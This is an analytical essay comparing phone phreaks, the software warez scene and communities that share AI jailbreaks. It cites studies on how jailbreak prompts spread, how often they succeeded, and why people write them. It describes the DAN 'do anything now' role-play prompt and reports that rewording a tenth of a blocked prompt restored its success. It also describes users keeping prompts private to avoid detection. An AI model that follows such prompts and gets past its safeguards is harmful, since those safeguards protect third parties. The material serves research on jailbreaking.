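# What the history of phone phreaking and software piracy shows about communities that trade AI jailbreaks

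## Phone phreaks, the warez scene and the people who share jailbreaks

A circumvention community is a group of people who find, share or sell bypasses, which are working methods of getting past a technical or commercial barrier that a provider has set up. Phone phreaks explored and manipulated the American telephone network from the 1950s onward, often to make free long-distance calls. The warez scene grew out of the home computing of the 1980s. It is a closed network of groups that race one another to release copyrighted software and media without authorization. A third community has traded jailbreaks since late 2022. Jailbreaks get an AI model to do what its provider built safeguards to prevent.

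Telephone companies, publishers and police spent decades trying to suppress phone phreaks and the warez scene. The results are some of the best evidence available on what might happen to the people who share AI jailbreaks. How far that evidence applies depends on what each community traded and on what the safeguards it bypassed were protecting.

### Phreaking, from the 1950s to 1984

AT&T, which ran the Bell System, held a monopoly on most US telephone service until the early 1980s. In the 1950s and 1960s it replaced long-distance operators with automatic switches, which passed instructions to one another as audible tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz reset a distant switch, and combinations of other tones stood for digits, so anyone who could make these sounds could control the switches. A caller dialed a toll-free number, played the 2,600-hertz tone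 to drop that call while keeping the long-distance line, and then played the digits of the number he wanted. Billing depended on the local switch, which did not react to the tone, so the second call was not billed.

AT&T had published all this itself. In *Phreaking Politics in Modern America*, Bruggeman (2026) describes an advertisement that likened long-distance dialing to playing a tune, an educational film that included the tone sequences, and articles from 1954 and 1960 in the company's engineering journal. Bruggeman argues that AT&T, as a monopoly, did not fear that its secrets would help a competitor. The 1960 article was the most detailed and, according to the phreaking historian Lapsley (2013), covered the frequencies behind each digit and even the handling of overseas calls.

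Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student in Washington State, found that article in his university library in 1960. Washington State Magazine reports that within weeks he built a crude tone generator from a nine-volt battery, a rotary dial and a single transistor. Over the following months he built a better one in a metal case that happened to be blue. This was, as far as anyone knows, the first blue box, a device that imitated the network's control tones to make free long-distance calls. According to Lapsley, a ten-minute call from Miami to Denver cost $5.90 in the mid-1950s, or about $48 after adjusting for inflation.

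The earliest known phreak got into the phone network in the mid-1950s, before Barclay. Publishers Weekly's review of Lapsley's *Exploding the Phone* mentions another pioneer, David Condon, who built a device to mimic the tones and get past the operator. Some phreaks needed hardly any equipment. Joe Engressia, a blind student with perfect pitch, could whistle the 2,600-hertz tone, and a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal also produced it. John Draper took the name Captain Crunch from that whistle and long claimed the discovery, but Bruggeman, following Lapsley, credits another phreak, Sid Bernay.

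By 1971 the phreaks had a network of their own, and the public learned of it that October from *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), a feature in Esquire magazine. It described a blue box maker under the pseudonym Al Gilbertson. Strangers began to call Gilbertson on the evening that newspapers reported his arrest. One told him to hang up and dial another number, which connected him to a dozen phreaks talking on a conference line that ran through a switching station in British Columbia. They told him their secrets because they assumed that a man the phone company was after must be trustworthy. He later gave Rosenbaum a list of about a dozen central figures, five of them blind.

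Lapsley credits Rosenbaum's article with having "introduced phreaking to the masses" in *Some Historical Documents*, the list of sources on his Exploding the Phone site. Steve Wozniak picked the article up from his mother's kitchen table the day before he started classes at Berkeley, according to an excerpt from Lapsley's book in Salon (2013). He took it for fiction, then showed it to Steve Jobs. Rosenbaum had deliberately left out some of the tone codes, and Gilbertson had told him that Bell had pulled the revealing journal from library shelves. Wozniak and Jobs still found the missing codes in an engineering journal, and they went on to build and sell blue boxes. Rosenbaum told this story years later in Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday!*, where he also mentioned an internal phone company memo that vouched for his article and put the losses from phreaking at $50 million a year.

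By the mid-1970s, front-page stories in the Wall Street Journal suggested that tens of thousands of Americans dabbled in phreaking. Nobody can say how many of them took it up because of Esquire, since people could also learn about it elsewhere. A syndicated newspaper article on the phreaks appeared at about the same time as the Esquire article. The activist Abbie Hoffman and Alan Fierstein, an engineering student who wrote as "Al Bell", had already started a newsletter, the *Youth International Party Line*, or YIPL, in June 1971. They presented phreaking as a protest against a monopoly with close ties to the military, and they asked readers to supply the contents and copy each issue for their friends.

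Fierstein also organized conventions in a New York hotel. The first, in 1972, barely filled a basement room, and phone company agents seemed to outnumber the phreaks. The next one crowded the hotel's ballroom, according to *Phone Phreak Convention* (Rosenbaum, 1973).

Hoffman stepped back in 1973 and the newsletter became TAP, which declared itself apolitical but later drifted toward libertarian politics. It closed in 1984. Bruggeman attributes the decline partly to a telephone system that was harder to break into, steady fraud prosecutions, and the appeal of home computers, which connected over telephone lines. Draper had told Rosenbaum in 1971 that the phone company was "nothing but a computer". *2600*, the magazine that replaced TAP in 1984, covered both telephones and computer hacking. Its founder named it after the tone.

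### The warez scene, from bulletin boards to public file sharing

The warez scene began on bulletin board systems, where computer hobbyists met in the 1980s. Each system was a single machine that users dialed into by telephone. Eve's *warez* (2021), the first scholarly book on the scene, traces it to hobbyists who removed the copy protection from commercial programs. Removing it was legal at first. The same community produced the demoscene, whose members wrote short animations to show off their programming. Crackers often attached such animations to the programs whose protection they had removed.

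In the mid-to-late 1990s the scene moved from bulletin boards to topsites, which are private file servers with fast connections and plenty of storage. Release groups, the teams that obtain, crack, package and publish works under their own names, put their releases on these servers first. The scene meant the releases to stay there, and its notices forbid members to sell them or pass them to public file-sharing networks, which members despise.

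The files still spread beyond the topsites. Eve describes the rest of piracy as a series of tiers below them. The next tier consists of boards whose members spread releases through hacked servers, followed by invitation-only sites for BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass files directly to one another. Public BitTorrent sites such as The Pirate Bay are lower still, and bootleggers who sell copies for cash are at the bottom. A small, secretive group at the top thus supplied a very large public it did not want to serve. Police raids on release groups, which began in the 1990s, targeted that top tier.

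Eve worked from leaked and archived documents, most of them from around 2000 and many written by groups advertising themselves. The documents are better evidence of the scene's rules and ambitions than of how many people took part.

### AI jailbreaks since 2022

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its provider usually trains it to refuse certain requests, by having people rate its answers and then training it further toward the ones they prefer. The provider usually also runs separate filters that check what users send and what the model returns, and block forbidden content. A jailbreak prompt is text that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly.

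Most people use a model through a chat page. Software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider uses a secret key to identify which account to bill. Providers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one.

The parameters of a closed model (the numbers set by training) stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor prompts, change its filters quickly and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer has no such control. Some open models hardly need jailbreaking. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) put questions from 13 forbidden categories to six models. Dolly, an open model that its developer had cleared for commercial use, answered about 86 percent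 of the time without a jailbreak.

That study is also the main record of how people began sharing jailbreaks. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people were posting jailbreaks almost at once, mostly on the discussion site Reddit and the chat service Discord. A Reddit forum for jailbreaks gathered 12,800 members in six months. Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts, where visitors could look them up.

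The jailbreaks were posted by 803 accounts, 632 of which did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. On these figures, the early jailbreakers look more like a crowd with a few regulars than a scene. But the researchers searched places that anyone could find, including Discord servers listed in a public directory, so they would have missed a closed group organized like a topsite. The 131 "jailbreak communities" they report are also clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people.

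The best evidence for the following years concerns what users type. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary chatbot conversations, including in specialized communities, and that this had not changed over time. Shen and colleagues had found that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but length is only one kind of complexity, and they compared prompts that people had chosen to share.

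The 2025 study presents its result as evidence against an escalating arms race and as a sign that safeguards are improving. But the result would look the same if simple tricks had kept working well enough that few people needed better ones. Averages across many users also reveal little about the few who are highly skilled, and in both older communities a small number of people found the bypasses that everyone else used.

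### Technique and access

All three communities have traded both techniques for getting past a barrier and access to the calls, programs or AI models behind it.

| Community | Technique | Access | What the barrier protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone phreaks | Blue box designs, lists of tones | Stolen calling codes | Revenue |
| Warez scene | Cracks | Pirated copies | Revenue |
| AI jailbreakers and resellers | Jailbreaks | Resold or stolen model use | Revenue and public safety |

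The same people often handled both goods. YIPL printed a blue box diagram in August 1972, and it also published guides to using stolen credit card codes, which let callers charge calls to somebody else. In the warez scene, a crack is often distributed inside the release it made possible. With AI the two trades can be quite separate, because people who sell access don't need to know any jailbreaks. An access reseller sells model use outside the provider's authorized channels. In stolen-key resale, often called LLMjacking, the seller hijacks a victim's account and the victim is billed for the use.

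A technique is easy to copy, and whoever passes it on still has it. At the 1973 convention, phreaks stood in a circle around a tone generator, plugged in their cassette recorders and went home with the tones. Once such knowledge has spread, it is almost impossible to recall. The Washington State library still holds its copy of the 1960 journal, with the number 2,600 underlined in pen. A provider can, however, change the system so that the technique stops working for everyone at once, as eventually happened with the control tones.

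A stolen calling code or a hijacked AI account is more like a supply of goods. Each use appears on someone's bill, and the owner can cancel that one code or account without changing the rest of the network, so the seller has to find another. Pirated copies fit this pattern badly. They give access to a work, but copying does not use them up and no publisher can cancel them. The same is true of a downloaded open-weight model, although its developer released it on purpose.

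What the barrier protects matters as much as what people trade. AT&T and the software publishers were defending income. Industry bodies, which Eve calls extremely partisan, once estimated that 38 percent of the world's software was pirated. Phreaks also learned to listen in on other people's calls, and students at Harvard and MIT used military lines to call Strategic Air Command bases, but the barrier they were getting around was mainly a billing system.

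An AI provider also has a billing system, and people who resell stolen keys attack it much as people with stolen calling codes attacked the phone company's. Its safeguards, however, are meant to keep the model from helping with things like malware or hate campaigns, and they mostly protect people other than the provider and the user. They also cover many requests that threaten nobody's life. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied succeeded most often in the forbidden categories of political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography.

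A jailbreaker may well be a paying customer who is billed for every token of the forbidden answer, in which case the provider loses no revenue. Cheaper long-distance calls took away one reason to own a blue box, which let phreaks call for free, but lower prices would not give this customer a reason to stop jailbreaking.

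## How the work is divided and the rules are enforced

The sociologists Joel Best and David Luckenbill devised a scale for how tightly rule-breakers organize. Loners have no contact with others who do the same thing. Colleagues know one another and trade information, but each acts alone. Peers act together. Mobs, in the old sense of a crew of pickpockets, give each member a special job, and formal organizations maintain this division of labor over long periods and distances. In *The social organization of the computer underground*, Meyer (1989) applied the scale to American phone phreaks, hackers and software pirates. He studied messages on the underground's own channels and found a wide social network made up mostly of colleagues. Only small groups came close to being peers.

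### How phreaks taught one another

Meyer's description of 1980s phreaks also fits the generation that Rosenbaum met in 1971. Somebody found a bypass, by reading an engineering journal or dialing odd numbers until something happened, and told other people. Rosenbaum's Esquire article describes a phreak who traveled up and down the West Coast in the 1960s, pasting tiny labels into phone books. The labels listed loop-arounds, pairs of test numbers that connected whoever called one to whoever called the other. Curious callers heard a recorded explanation of how the lines worked, followed by more numbers and a notice that the recording would stop at six o'clock so that they and their friends could try the line.

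Conference lines served people who already knew something, though a beginner who got onto one could ask a dozen more experienced phreaks a question at once. The newsletter YIPL reached people who had never spoken to a phreak. Its readers supplied the contents, so it also collected discoveries from people who had no other way to exchange them.

Phreaks taught each other but produced very little together. A phreak who had learned the tones and had a blue box could make a call without anyone's help. Some people specialized in building boxes, as Wozniak and Jobs did for a while, but most phreaks did the whole job themselves. They also had little need for rules about quality, because a wrong tone failed to connect the call, so bad advice was exposed the first time somebody used it. Phreaks could do little to punish anyone beyond refusing to talk to him.

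### From the shop to the topsite

Release groups in the warez scene are much more organized. On Meyer's scale, a release group is a mob, and the scene as a whole, with its written rules and decades of history, comes close to a formal organization. Meyer classed the pirates of the late 1980s as colleagues, a looser category. Either the scene became more organized over the following decade, or its inner groups used channels Meyer could not read.

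*Order in the Warez Scene* (Chandra, 2016) gives the best account of how the groups work. A supplier gets a legal copy of a program, either by buying it or through a contact in a shop or a software company. Many copies arrive before the program goes on sale, and groups work hard to recruit well-connected suppliers. The cracker then works out how the copy protection operates and removes it. Testers check that the result runs, since a bad crack damages the group's reputation.

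Next, a packager removes whatever the program doesn't need and splits the rest into small files, which are easier to move over a slow network. The packager also adds an information file, a custom that a group called The Humble Guys introduced in 1990. This file serves as the group's proof that the work is its own, and it contains installation instructions, elaborate pictures made of typed characters, boasts, and greetings to other groups.

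Couriers carry the finished package to the topsites and between them. They rank well below the release groups, and automated scripts have taken over much of their work. Databases record every release so groups can avoid repeating one another's work.

No one is assigned the last step, leaking releases to the public, because the groups forbid it. The group's name usually stays in the file name as a release moves down the tiers. People who have no contact with the scene search for releases by groups they trust, and so benefit from an inspection system that was not meant for them.

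### Written rules, nukes and bans

Chandra's evidence on the rules comes from the groups' own writing between 1989 and 2010. It includes 18,398 information files from 432 groups that released PC games, and 2,152 notices from groups to the rest of the scene.

On July 6, 1996, the five leading PC games groups formed the Standards of Piracy Association and issued one of the first written sets of rules for game releases. They also banned a group called ROR for releasing "nothing but fakes and betas". ROR carried on as Reflux, and Hybrid, one of the five, added a line to its information files announcing the change.

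The arrangement lasted two years. In 1998 one of its founders, the group Razor 1911, decided on its own to make its releases larger. Another group, Paradigm, supported the change, while a third, Class, opposed it. The three argued in their information files for more than two months before agreeing on new rules, which they issued as a council called The Faction. Other groups could join the council by invitation and vote. From 2000 onward, broader councils issued the rule-sets and voted on changes.

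Groups enforce the rules mainly by checking one another's work. A nuke is a public mark that a release breaks the rules. A group that duplicates an earlier release, even by accident, can expect a nuke, and the scene removes the file. When a release doesn't work, a rival group can put out a corrected version labeled "proper", but it has to explain what was wrong with the original. In March 2000 the group Myth issued its own version of the game *Gunship!* because Class had broken a rule that had come into force that same week. Myth had compressed the sound files and pointed out that its version was 15 disks smaller.

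Groups publicly accuse offenders who do more than botch a release. In February 2007 a group called TNT accused another, Unleashed, of stealing releases, talking about itself on public channels and recruiting strangers from public forums. TNT attached 178 files as evidence. Unleashed went on releasing games, but the other groups stopped greeting it in their information files. Such a snub matters in the scene because recognition from other groups is most of what a group gets from a release.

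The scene has no application process for newcomers. Early groups printed contact details but removed them after the police raids, and TNT told readers that any email address or website in its name was fake. A would-be member needs an insider to introduce him, and usually something to offer, such as a source of unreleased games.

In their information files, groups repeat the ban on selling releases. The group Rituel wrote that its members paid for their own games with wages from ordinary jobs, and it urged readers who liked a game to buy it. Such statements are good evidence that the rule existed but weaker evidence that everyone obeyed it, since a group that sold copies would be unlikely to admit it there.

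### Whether Ostrom's conditions fit

Chandra uses the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom to explain the scene's long life. Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests. It is hard to keep people out of them, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the others. She found communities that had looked after theirs for a very long time, although economists had generally expected users to ruin such resources unless a government regulated them or private owners divided them up. She listed eight conditions that these communities shared.

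Chandra treats the competition itself as the resource in the warez scene, rather than the cracked games, because copying doesn't use the games up. Groups earn reputation by competing, and a group that fakes releases or steals credit slightly devalues everyone else's reputation. Chandra tests the first seven of Ostrom's conditions and finds that the scene broadly meets them, but leaves out the eighth, which concerns large resources with several layers of management.

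Some of the conditions fit very well. Members monitor one another constantly, and penalties rise from insults to lost greetings to a permanent ban. The groups also revise the rules as games get larger and networks get faster. Boundaries are clear in the sense that outsiders can't get in, though ROR's change of name shows how hard it is to keep out a group that already knows how the community works.

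Some of Ostrom's other conditions fit less well. In her communities, the people who live under the rules can help change them. In the scene, five groups wrote the rules for everyone else in 1996, and Chandra finds broadly democratic councils only from 2000. The scene was nearly 20 years old by then, so this condition can't explain how it lasted that long. Ostrom also calls for easy ways to settle disputes, but three leading groups took more than two months to settle their quarrel in 1998.

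The seventh condition, that outside authorities do not challenge a community's right to make its own rules, fits the scene least well. Police raids challenge that right. Chandra argues that secrecy has kept the raids from being serious enough to matter, but hiding from an authority is different from being left alone by it, and it creates problems that a fishing village doesn't have. For example, every newcomer is a possible informant, so the scene has to turn away people who might be useful.

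The monitoring and the penalties are well documented, and the study can show that Ostrom's conditions were present. But it covers only one surviving community, so showing that those conditions kept the scene alive would require a comparison with similar communities that fell apart. The study focuses on PC games partly because that branch of the scene had lasted longest. Chandra, who had watched the scene for almost nine years, also coded all the data alone and took the starting categories partly from Ostrom's framework.

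### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

People who shared jailbreaks in 2023 managed without almost all of this. Shen and colleagues identified their 1,405 jailbreaks largely by the labels that users had put on their own posts. On Reddit, they took posts tagged as jailbreaks and the prompts on a forum devoted to jailbreaks. On Discord, they inspected the 20 largest servers that a public directory listed under "ChatGPT" and chose six that had channels for collecting prompts. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

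The most productive of the 28 persistent contributors, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. This user quickly moved on from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models. Nothing in the study suggests that the 28 worked as a team.

An algorithm built the study's 131 clusters purely from similarities in wording, so the clusters were not teams either. Two people whose prompts fall into the same cluster may never have communicated.

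The clusters do show what happened to a jailbreak after someone posted it. About 91 percent of them contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters involved an average of two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, compared with 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days for the large ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and varied the jailbreaks that worked and let the others disappear. Prompts in the earliest large cluster told ChatGPT to play DAN ("do anything now"), a character who could ignore the rules. These prompts appeared on Reddit in January 2023, reached other forums within about a month, and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had trained its models to resist them.

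This selection was rough quality control, and its results were mixed. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and tried each one on six models with 390 forbidden questions, asking every question five times. On GPT-3.5 the average prompt succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the best succeeded almost always. Five prompts worked more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. But some prompts did worse than a plain request, a fault that would have gotten a release group's work nuked within days. GPT-3.5 wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked plainly, but refused when asked with one of the jailbreaks, because the prompt had cast it in a sexual role that had nothing to do with emails.

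OpenAI responded, and about 71 percent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT it released on November 6, 2023. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48 to 86 percent. People without special skill could therefore have made some of the blocked prompts work again. Three separate filters, which screened text outside the model, lowered success rates by at most nine percentage points.

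A few users tried to keep their jailbreaks secret. One large cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and the researchers found users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly because they feared detection. Most jailbreaks started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites much sooner, after an average of 23 days. The request for secrecy resembles the warez scene's ban on public sharing, but the Discord users had no nukes or bans to enforce it, and the prompts still became public.

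The main source of new jailbreaks shifted to websites in September 2023. Reddit and Discord had together supplied at least 62 percent in every earlier month, and afterward websites supplied about three quarters or more. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sites such as FlowGPT, where users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, while the forums were used more for promotion. These sites in effect did the packager's job, so visitors no longer had to copy anything.

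### What later measurements add

Part of that shift may have been a change in what people were posting. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data that Shen and colleagues had released. It started with 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks, a larger set than the 1,405, and found that only about a third were reusable, meaning that a user could attach any forbidden question to them. It discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT, as single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to produce sexually explicit text. So the rise of the websites probably reflects a growing taste for explicit role-play as well as a migration of jailbreakers from the forums. The two studies also counted different things, because *JailbreaksOverTime* excluded these single-purpose prompts even though they still get past a safeguard.

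Piet and colleagues also describe JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024 and served some of the same functions as the warez scene's inspectors. Users submitted prompts, which went online after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it failed, and the site listed the most popular first. The votes helped visitors choose prompts but didn't penalize users who posted ones that failed.

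The researchers used archived copies of those votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have picked on each day of 2023. The popular choices changed slowly. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. However, about three quarters of the jailbreaks in the test were drawn from just 76 prompts on that one site, so the figures are weak evidence of what went on in private.

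The best count for 2025 is *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May. Of these, 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit and 18 percent from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study did not monitor the prompt-sharing websites, so it doesn't show whether they kept their lead. It also altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models, and only 2.0 percent of attempts succeeded. That is far below the 69 percent of 2023, but the comparison is unfair because the alterations, which included translation and encoding, may well have spoiled some prompts that worked as posted.

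A few people still write jailbreaks for a large audience. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) describes a Reddit forum for jailbreaking Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week, or 250 visitors for every contribution. One man wrote one of the most discussed jailbreaks there, offers different versions of it for different models, and distributes it through Reddit, GitHub and a personal website, doing the work of cracker, packager and courier himself.

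People outside such forums jailbreak too. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found 228 who had tried it, 168 men and 60 women. Many did it to test the chatbot's limits, for amusement, or to get information it had refused to give. The newest and longest-standing users were the most likely to have tried it. In the warez scene, by contrast, newcomers do not get far.

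*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found that jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations, but this supports this picture less strongly than it seems to. The study covered 2.2 million conversations and counted one as a jailbreak attempt when software rated the user's words as toxic. That method would include abusive users with no interest in jailbreaking and miss people who pasted in politely worded jailbreaks.

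### Why a jailbreak needs less organization than a cracked game

| | Phone phreaks | Warez scene | AI jailbreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A blue box or a good ear, and someone to learn from | A scarce skill or contact, and an introduction | A chat account and some text to paste |
| Secrecy | Loose, with a newsletter and open conventions | Strict about people, though the files leak | Mostly public, with some private sharing |
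| Quality control | The call connects or it doesn't | Testers, rival groups, nukes and bans | Users try it, comment and vote |

Most of the jobs in a release group exist because a game is hard to get early, hard to crack and large. A jailbreaker needs no supplier, since the provider offers the model to everyone. Writing the prompt takes patience and a feel for language, but not the ability to take a program apart. The average jailbreak in 2023 was about a page long, so nobody has to compress it or split it up, and people can copy and paste it instead of using a courier. Anyone who reads the post can test it in a minute. People who each contribute once can therefore find, check and spread jailbreaks with hardly any coordination. They are loners and colleagues on Meyer's scale.

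A cracked game keeps working, but a jailbreak for a closed model works only until the provider fixes the weakness it exploits. Somebody has to keep rewriting it, which helps explain why a few persistent authors matter so much in a community whose other members don't stay long.

It also makes a working jailbreak resemble one of Ostrom's fisheries more closely than the warez scene's competition does. Copying the text is free, but each public posting makes it more likely that the provider will notice and close the gap for everyone. The Discord users who asked others to keep quiet understood this. But jailbreakers on public forums can't limit who uses a prompt or punish someone who posts it somewhere more visible. By Ostrom's reasoning, they can be expected to use up good jailbreaks quickly, and any group that wants to keep one will have to close itself to outsiders, as the warez scene did. In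 2023 there was little pressure to do so, because highly effective prompts could stay online for months and still work.

The quality of a jailbreak is harder to judge than that of a cracked game, which a tester can play to see whether it crashes. A quick test of a jailbreak shows whether the model answers, but not necessarily whether the answer is correct. This hardly matters for an explicit story, but someone who asks for technical instructions may be unable to tell good ones from plausible nonsense, and votes from other people who can't tell either are not much help.

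## How status is earned and lost

Votes on a prompt-sharing site reward the person who posted a jailbreak, whether or not the answers it produces are correct. Such rewards matter because much of the work in all three communities is unpaid. A cracker may spend weeks removing the copy protection from a game that his group then gives away. In return, he can expect the respect of people who understand how hard the job was. Each community has had its own idea of what deserves that respect.

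### Rare knowledge among the phreaks

A phreak's standing depended on knowing things about the network that other people didn't. In Rosenbaum's Esquire article, Captain Crunch described calling himself around the world. He routed the call through Tokyo, India, Greece, South Africa, South America and London to a second telephone beside him, where he heard his own voice about 20 seconds late. The call had no practical use, but it showed that he knew how to get from one country's switches to the next, which very few people could do.

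Prestige of this kind fades as the knowledge spreads. A phreak won respect by explaining a trick on a conference line, but then everyone listening knew it too, so he needed a new one to keep impressing them. A blue box must have impressed people much less after YIPL printed the diagram.

Phreaks had no good way to settle who had discovered something, since most discoveries spread by word of mouth. That helps explain how Draper could take credit for the Cap'n Crunch whistle for so long.

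### Races in the warez scene

The warez scene keeps records of releases and uses them to decide which group released a game first. A group that finishes second with the same game gets no credit, and its release is "nuked", or marked as invalid.

Eve describes a separate contest among couriers. When a group publishes a release on one topsite, couriers race to copy it to others. Each upload earns the courier credit toward downloads and counts in the topsite's weekly table, which is used to compile charts covering many sites. A courier who scores too low loses his account, so a good reputation from last year won't protect him for long. Some couriers use software that moves releases automatically. Other members disapprove of this, though it seems to be widespread, and they sometimes announce releases that don't exist to detect the programs. Eve compares these couriers to high-frequency traders,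 who place their servers next to a stock exchange to gain a tiny fraction of a second.

Rehn (2004), in *The politics of contraband*, calls this system an honor economy. His 2001 doctoral thesis is titled *Electronic Potlatch*. A potlatch is a ceremonial feast among Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest at which the host gains rank by giving property away, and rivals may then try to give more. Rehn describes the scene as a similarly competitive gift economy, in which groups answer each other's releases with their own and the honor goes to whoever was first.

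The emphasis on speed makes sense because a group can't distinguish itself by giving away more copies of the same game. A host who gives away a hundred blankets has plainly given more than one who gives away ten, but a file takes almost no effort to copy and nobody needs it twice. Only one group can be the first to release a game, and the rule against duplicates protects that distinction.

Topsite couriers upload partly to earn download credit, which is closer to barter than to gift-giving. Eve (2020), writing on his website, argues that prestige gets members access to sites and so to pirated files, but that they care very little about the files and a great deal about their reputations. If so, download credit is mostly another measure of reputation. But his evidence comes largely from the scene's own documents, and members who look down on ordinary pirates have a reason to understate how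 much they want the files.

### What a count of 3,164 groups can show

In *Welcome to the scene*, Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois (2012) used an index of releases from 2003 to 2009, which contained 3,164 active groups. Most were active for two months or less. How much a group released correlated strongly with how much recognition it received from its peers.

This is what one would expect if groups work for recognition, but it doesn't prove that they do. A group's standing could also increase its output. Eve writes in *Out Now*, punctum books' announcement of his book, that groups compete to recruit well-regarded crackers who are leaving their rivals. A famous group presumably finds this easier, and with better crackers it can release more. A good supplier could also raise both a group's output and its standing. And a correlation between groups can't show why any individual member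 does the work.

The short lives of most groups also have more than one possible explanation. Many new groups probably gave up after failing to win recognition. But the group that the Standards of Piracy Association banned in 1996 carried on under another name, and an index organized by name would list such a group as two, each with a shorter life than the real one.

*Wars Of The Warez*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, looked at motives more directly by observing crackers online. Many were working on Denuvo, a commercial system that protects games from copying. The thesis attributes their unpaid work to competition, the creative pleasure of solving a hard problem, and the appeal of the scene's art and atmosphere. Only competition clearly depends on recognition from others, so a cracker who enjoys the puzzle might carry on without it.

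Prestige in the scene also serves a different purpose from the reputation scores on criminal forums, where members need to know who will cheat them. Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2016), in *The ecology of trust among hackers*, analyzed 449,478 ratings of the trustworthiness of 29,985 people on the largest hacking forum, collected over 27 months. Only 2.4 percent of the forum's members took part in three quarters of these exchanges, so the scores were of limited use for judging everyone else. Other groups, and eventually the public, can use a release group's name to judge how good its work is likely to be, but not whether its members can be trusted with money.

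### Why the first jailbreakers did it

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) provides the best evidence on jailbreakers' motives. It draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was at most two months old. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers had also approached 12 people who weren't men, and four of them agreed to talk.

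The interviews totaled 1,603 minutes, averaging just under an hour each, and many included a live demonstration. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the tags into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related.

Most participants did it in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One described going into a kind of trance of trial and error and losing an hour or two to something he hadn't meant to try. Another, asked about the purpose, replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One thought the head of OpenAI was too sure of having AI under control, and wanted people to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent.

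When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned the credit they got for adding something good to the discussion, or the attention they got on social media. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and said that about 100,000 people saw the result. Another, who used to perform improvised comedy, said that publishing his experiments and talking to the people who responded were part of the game. Some had careers in mind, and one admitted that he wanted somebody to hire him to do this.

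A jailbreaker's potential audience is much larger than a cracker's, because people don't need to know programming to enjoy a jailbreak as they do to appreciate an elegant crack. Anyone who can read can enjoy a chatbot's instructions for raising the dead, one of the challenges that participants set themselves. As a result, entertaining jailbreaks can earn more recognition than important ones. Several participants doubted that the examples that got the most attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful.

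The community was small and fairly generous. One participant put its active core at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who tried out one another's ideas in group chats. Participants were careful about credit. One who collected jailbreaks in a blog post insisted that most of the examples were other people's and pointed out that the screenshots showed those people's names. Only one participant recalled any criticism for publishing jailbreaks, and that had happened once. Even professionals on company teams built their methods from what others had posted. Professionals also had an invitation-only Slack group, so part of the community was closed from the start.

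Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity was non-malicious, but they chose to study people who shared jailbreaks openly, and they relied on what those people said about themselves. Anyone with a criminal purpose had good reason to stay away. One interviewee also joined the researchers and helped analyze the interviews. Because the method is meant to find the range of motives and not to count them, the study doesn't show how many jailbreakers do it for fun. It also took place before jailbreaking could bring much fame.

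### Pliny the Liberator and launch day

The most famous jailbreaker uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that he had broken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous 18 months within hours or days of launch. His collection of jailbreaks on GitHub had more than 10,000 stars, which users give to bookmark or "like" a project. According to an admiring profile by One Inc, he also founded a Discord community with more than 20,000 members, has over 100,000 followers online, and has advised AI companies and investors.

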